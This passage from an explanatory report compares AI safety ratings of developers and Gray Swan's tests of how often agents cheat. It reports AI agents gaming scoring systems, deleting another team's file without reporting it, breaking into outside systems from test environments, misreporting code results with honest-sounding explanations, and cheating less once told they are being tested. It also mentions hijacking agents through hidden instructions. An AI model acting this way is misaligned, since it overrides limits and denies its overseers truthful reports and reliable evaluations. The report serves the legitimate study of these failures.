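| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Small differences in these scores mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, though one sentence in the index lists its grade as a C+. In a domain graded by all seven reviewers, a single reviewer raising OpenAI's grade by a full letter would have raised its overall score by about 0.024, roughly the amount it needed. OpenAI's drop from a C+ also may not reflect worse conduct, because the institute had just added indicators for major safety incidents and military use.

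Five of the nine companies had published and updated a safety framework, but the institute concluded that these frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. They also objected that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause and that OpenAI's leaders could override their safety advisers.

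### Twelve frameworks scored against older industries

In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks, but in much more detail. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and weighted each by how important they thought it was. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

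A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scores higher than a promise to "consider" something. Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the group published its reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The criteria describe an ideal, so these percentages don't measure how safe a developer is compared with an airline.

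The weakest area was risk analysis, where even a framework combining every company's best provisions would score only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they will accept. Without such a limit, nobody can check whether a threshold is in the right place. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger it had not already listed. Governance was weak because few companies have adopted the good provisions that exist. A framework combining those provisions would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

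Across all four areas, a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median, and it could do this in a few weeks without adding any safeguards. The researchers say they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a developer could set a threshold so high that nothing would trigger it and still score well. A developer could also score well for commitments it then ignores. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card.

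SaferAI replies that its criteria cover things a developer should put in writing, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of the low scores, but it supports the high ones less, because someone still has to check that the company does what it wrote.

The institute's grades for frameworks don't provide that check, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second in both ratings, but this agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

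A third kind of rating, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores disclosure item by item. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. Such points reward openness whether or not the practice is safe. Openness also matters to the other ratings, because raters can only grade what they can see. They may be able to see less now, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about foundation models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

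### How much of the index rests on documents

SaferAI bases its scores entirely on documents. The institute's index is more mixed, and the next table sorts its 37 indicators by what each mainly measures. The institute does not sort them this way, and some placements are debatable. Tests that a company runs or pays for count as decisions, published research as documents, and a model's behaviour on benchmarks as an outcome.

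| Domain | Documents | Decisions | Technical changes | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All 37 indicators | 18 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Estimated share of the overall grade | 51% | 30% | 10% | 9% |

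The last row assumes that reviewers give the indicators within a domain equal weight, though they don't have to. On that assumption, about half of a company's grade depends on documents and less than a tenth on outcomes. Reclassifying the most doubtful indicators, such as published research or a company's legal structure, would put the share for documents between about 45% and 60%.

Reviewers also learn about the other half mostly from documents. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also admits that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. If a company kept an excellent monitor secret, the reviewers would have no reason to grade that company higher than one with no monitor.

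### Whether Meta rose by publishing more

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, which makes it a useful test of whether paperwork improves a company's rating. But its grade rose only from D to D+. Three other companies had a D in December 2025, and all of them fell, so Meta would probably have gained places even if its grade had stayed the same.

The framework also did not affect Meta's rank. If Meta had published none and scored zero in that domain, its overall score would have dropped by about 0.3, to roughly 1.0. Its grade would have fallen from D+ to D, but it would still have come fourth, ahead of Z.ai, which scored 0.88.

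Reviewers credited Meta not only for its documents but also for running more tests of its own, bringing in more outside testing, and offering bounties to people who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. They also marked it down where its conduct contradicted its documents. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. SaferAI's method would not detect such a contradiction. SaferAI scored Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while the institute put Google DeepMind well ahead.

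xAI's result is better evidence that publishing is not enough. It has a framework, but the reviewers gave it only a D for it, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. A company at the very bottom has more to gain. If Mistral published a framework that earned a C, it could add up to a third of a point and double its overall score, though it would still fail.

In August, about a month after the index raised Meta's grade to a D+, The Information reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Readers had no warning of this from the higher grade. The incident shows that a D+ is little guide to a company's test environments, though one incident is not enough to judge whether Meta had become safer or less safe since December.

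### The people who do the grading

Reviewers' judgement makes the index harder to game than a checklist, because a company can't predict what will impress a reviewer such as Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who is one of the seven. It also makes the grades harder to check. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or split between a B and a D. SaferAI publishes the reasoning behind every score, so a company can dispute its score but can also see exactly what text to add to raise it.

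The raters have their own aims. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, who disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework, is also at Encode. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

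Some indicators also reflect the institute's views. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company could oppose that policy and still run a very careful laboratory.

A pessimistic panel will tend to give every company lower grades, so its views probably affect the grades more than the ranking. No company got above a D+ for existential safety. A less pessimistic panel might have given the same companies Cs, but it would probably still have ranked Anthropic above Mistral.

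Mistral, which is at the bottom of the index, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with the safety controls they need. The objection is partly valid for indicators such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no framework or why its models did badly on safety benchmarks.

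The institute's survey has 35 questions, and five of the nine companies answered it in 2026. Answering helps a company because participation is itself an indicator and the answers serve as evidence for other indicators. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh, but the reviewers also had more serious concerns, including reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that the number of replies "shows that they care". That seems generous, since a large company can answer 35 questions without changing anything.

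Unflattering disclosures are better evidence. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing had not finished until after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers then recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. The institute published this advice in July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. The advice came much closer to identifying the problem than OpenAI's grade for risk assessment, which was the joint highest at the time.

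### Measuring how often agents cheat

A rater can also test a company's models instead of relying on its documents. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

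The table sets some of the results beside the developers' grades from July.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Developer | Developer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | OpenAI | C |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Anthropic | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Google DeepMind | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Anthropic | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Google DeepMind | C |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | xAI | F |
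| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Google DeepMind | C |

The two orders agree fairly well if each company is represented by its best model here. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead both, and xAI is far behind. Z.ai also trails the top three in both. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Z.ai's open model among the worst cheaters, and Faisal gives a range of 16.6% to 44.1% for the open models. Among these five companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. A random order would match the index this closely about one time in 24.

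If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google DeepMind, the company drops from third to fifth among the five companies. A random order would then match the index at least as well about one time in four, so the match would be very weak evidence that the index predicts cheating. The support for that claim therefore depends on which Google model is used.

A single company grade can't describe both of those models. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a bigger gap than the one between Neon and Grok 4.7. Google may have improved its training between the two, or Flash may have been worse at doing the tasks honestly. Either way, a customer choosing an agent needs the result for that specific model. A company grade is more useful for company-wide matters, such as whether the company reports incidents or who can stop a launch.

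The dates also weaken the comparison. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon came out in November. In between, OpenAI had its break-in and tightened its controls. Those events may partly explain its low cheating rate, but they came too late to affect its grade.

### Limits of the cheating test

The sample is small. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. If each scenario had only one variant, that would make 125 runs, and a score of 0.8% would be a single case of cheating. Some scenarios may have had several variants. Faisal reports a margin of error of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. Luck could therefore explain part of the gap between Anthropic's newest models and Gemini 4 Neon, but not the gap between any of these models and Grok 4.7.

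Cheating is also only one kind of bad behaviour. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in a Gray Swan test of whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Astra, with its cybersecurity filters switched off, attacked targets outside its task more often than older OpenAI models did.

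Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The AI Security Institute used an AI monitor for its measurements and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

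Results can change a lot with the choice of tasks. Gray Swan found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated equally often. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable and about 30% for Opus on an unfinished benchmark. Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code, but its explanations sounded so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders were wrongly accusing it.

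Gray Swan has commercial interests as well. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. OpenAI's models took the top four places in the cheating test. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and publishes the results for each model and environment. It is also building more tests with Nvidia, but it still reported that attackers had hijacked an Nvidia model in 94.3% of cases. Its precautions are reasonable, but readers can't inspect the scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they don't end up in training data.

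Keeping tests private doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark, and Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

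If Fable recognised all of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, and the same ratio held, its 4.1% would correspond to about 20% on work it believed was real. Gray Swan could check this by adding peralice's line to its own scenarios and publishing both rates. A large drop would support the original figure, because it would suggest that the model had not already recognised the tests.
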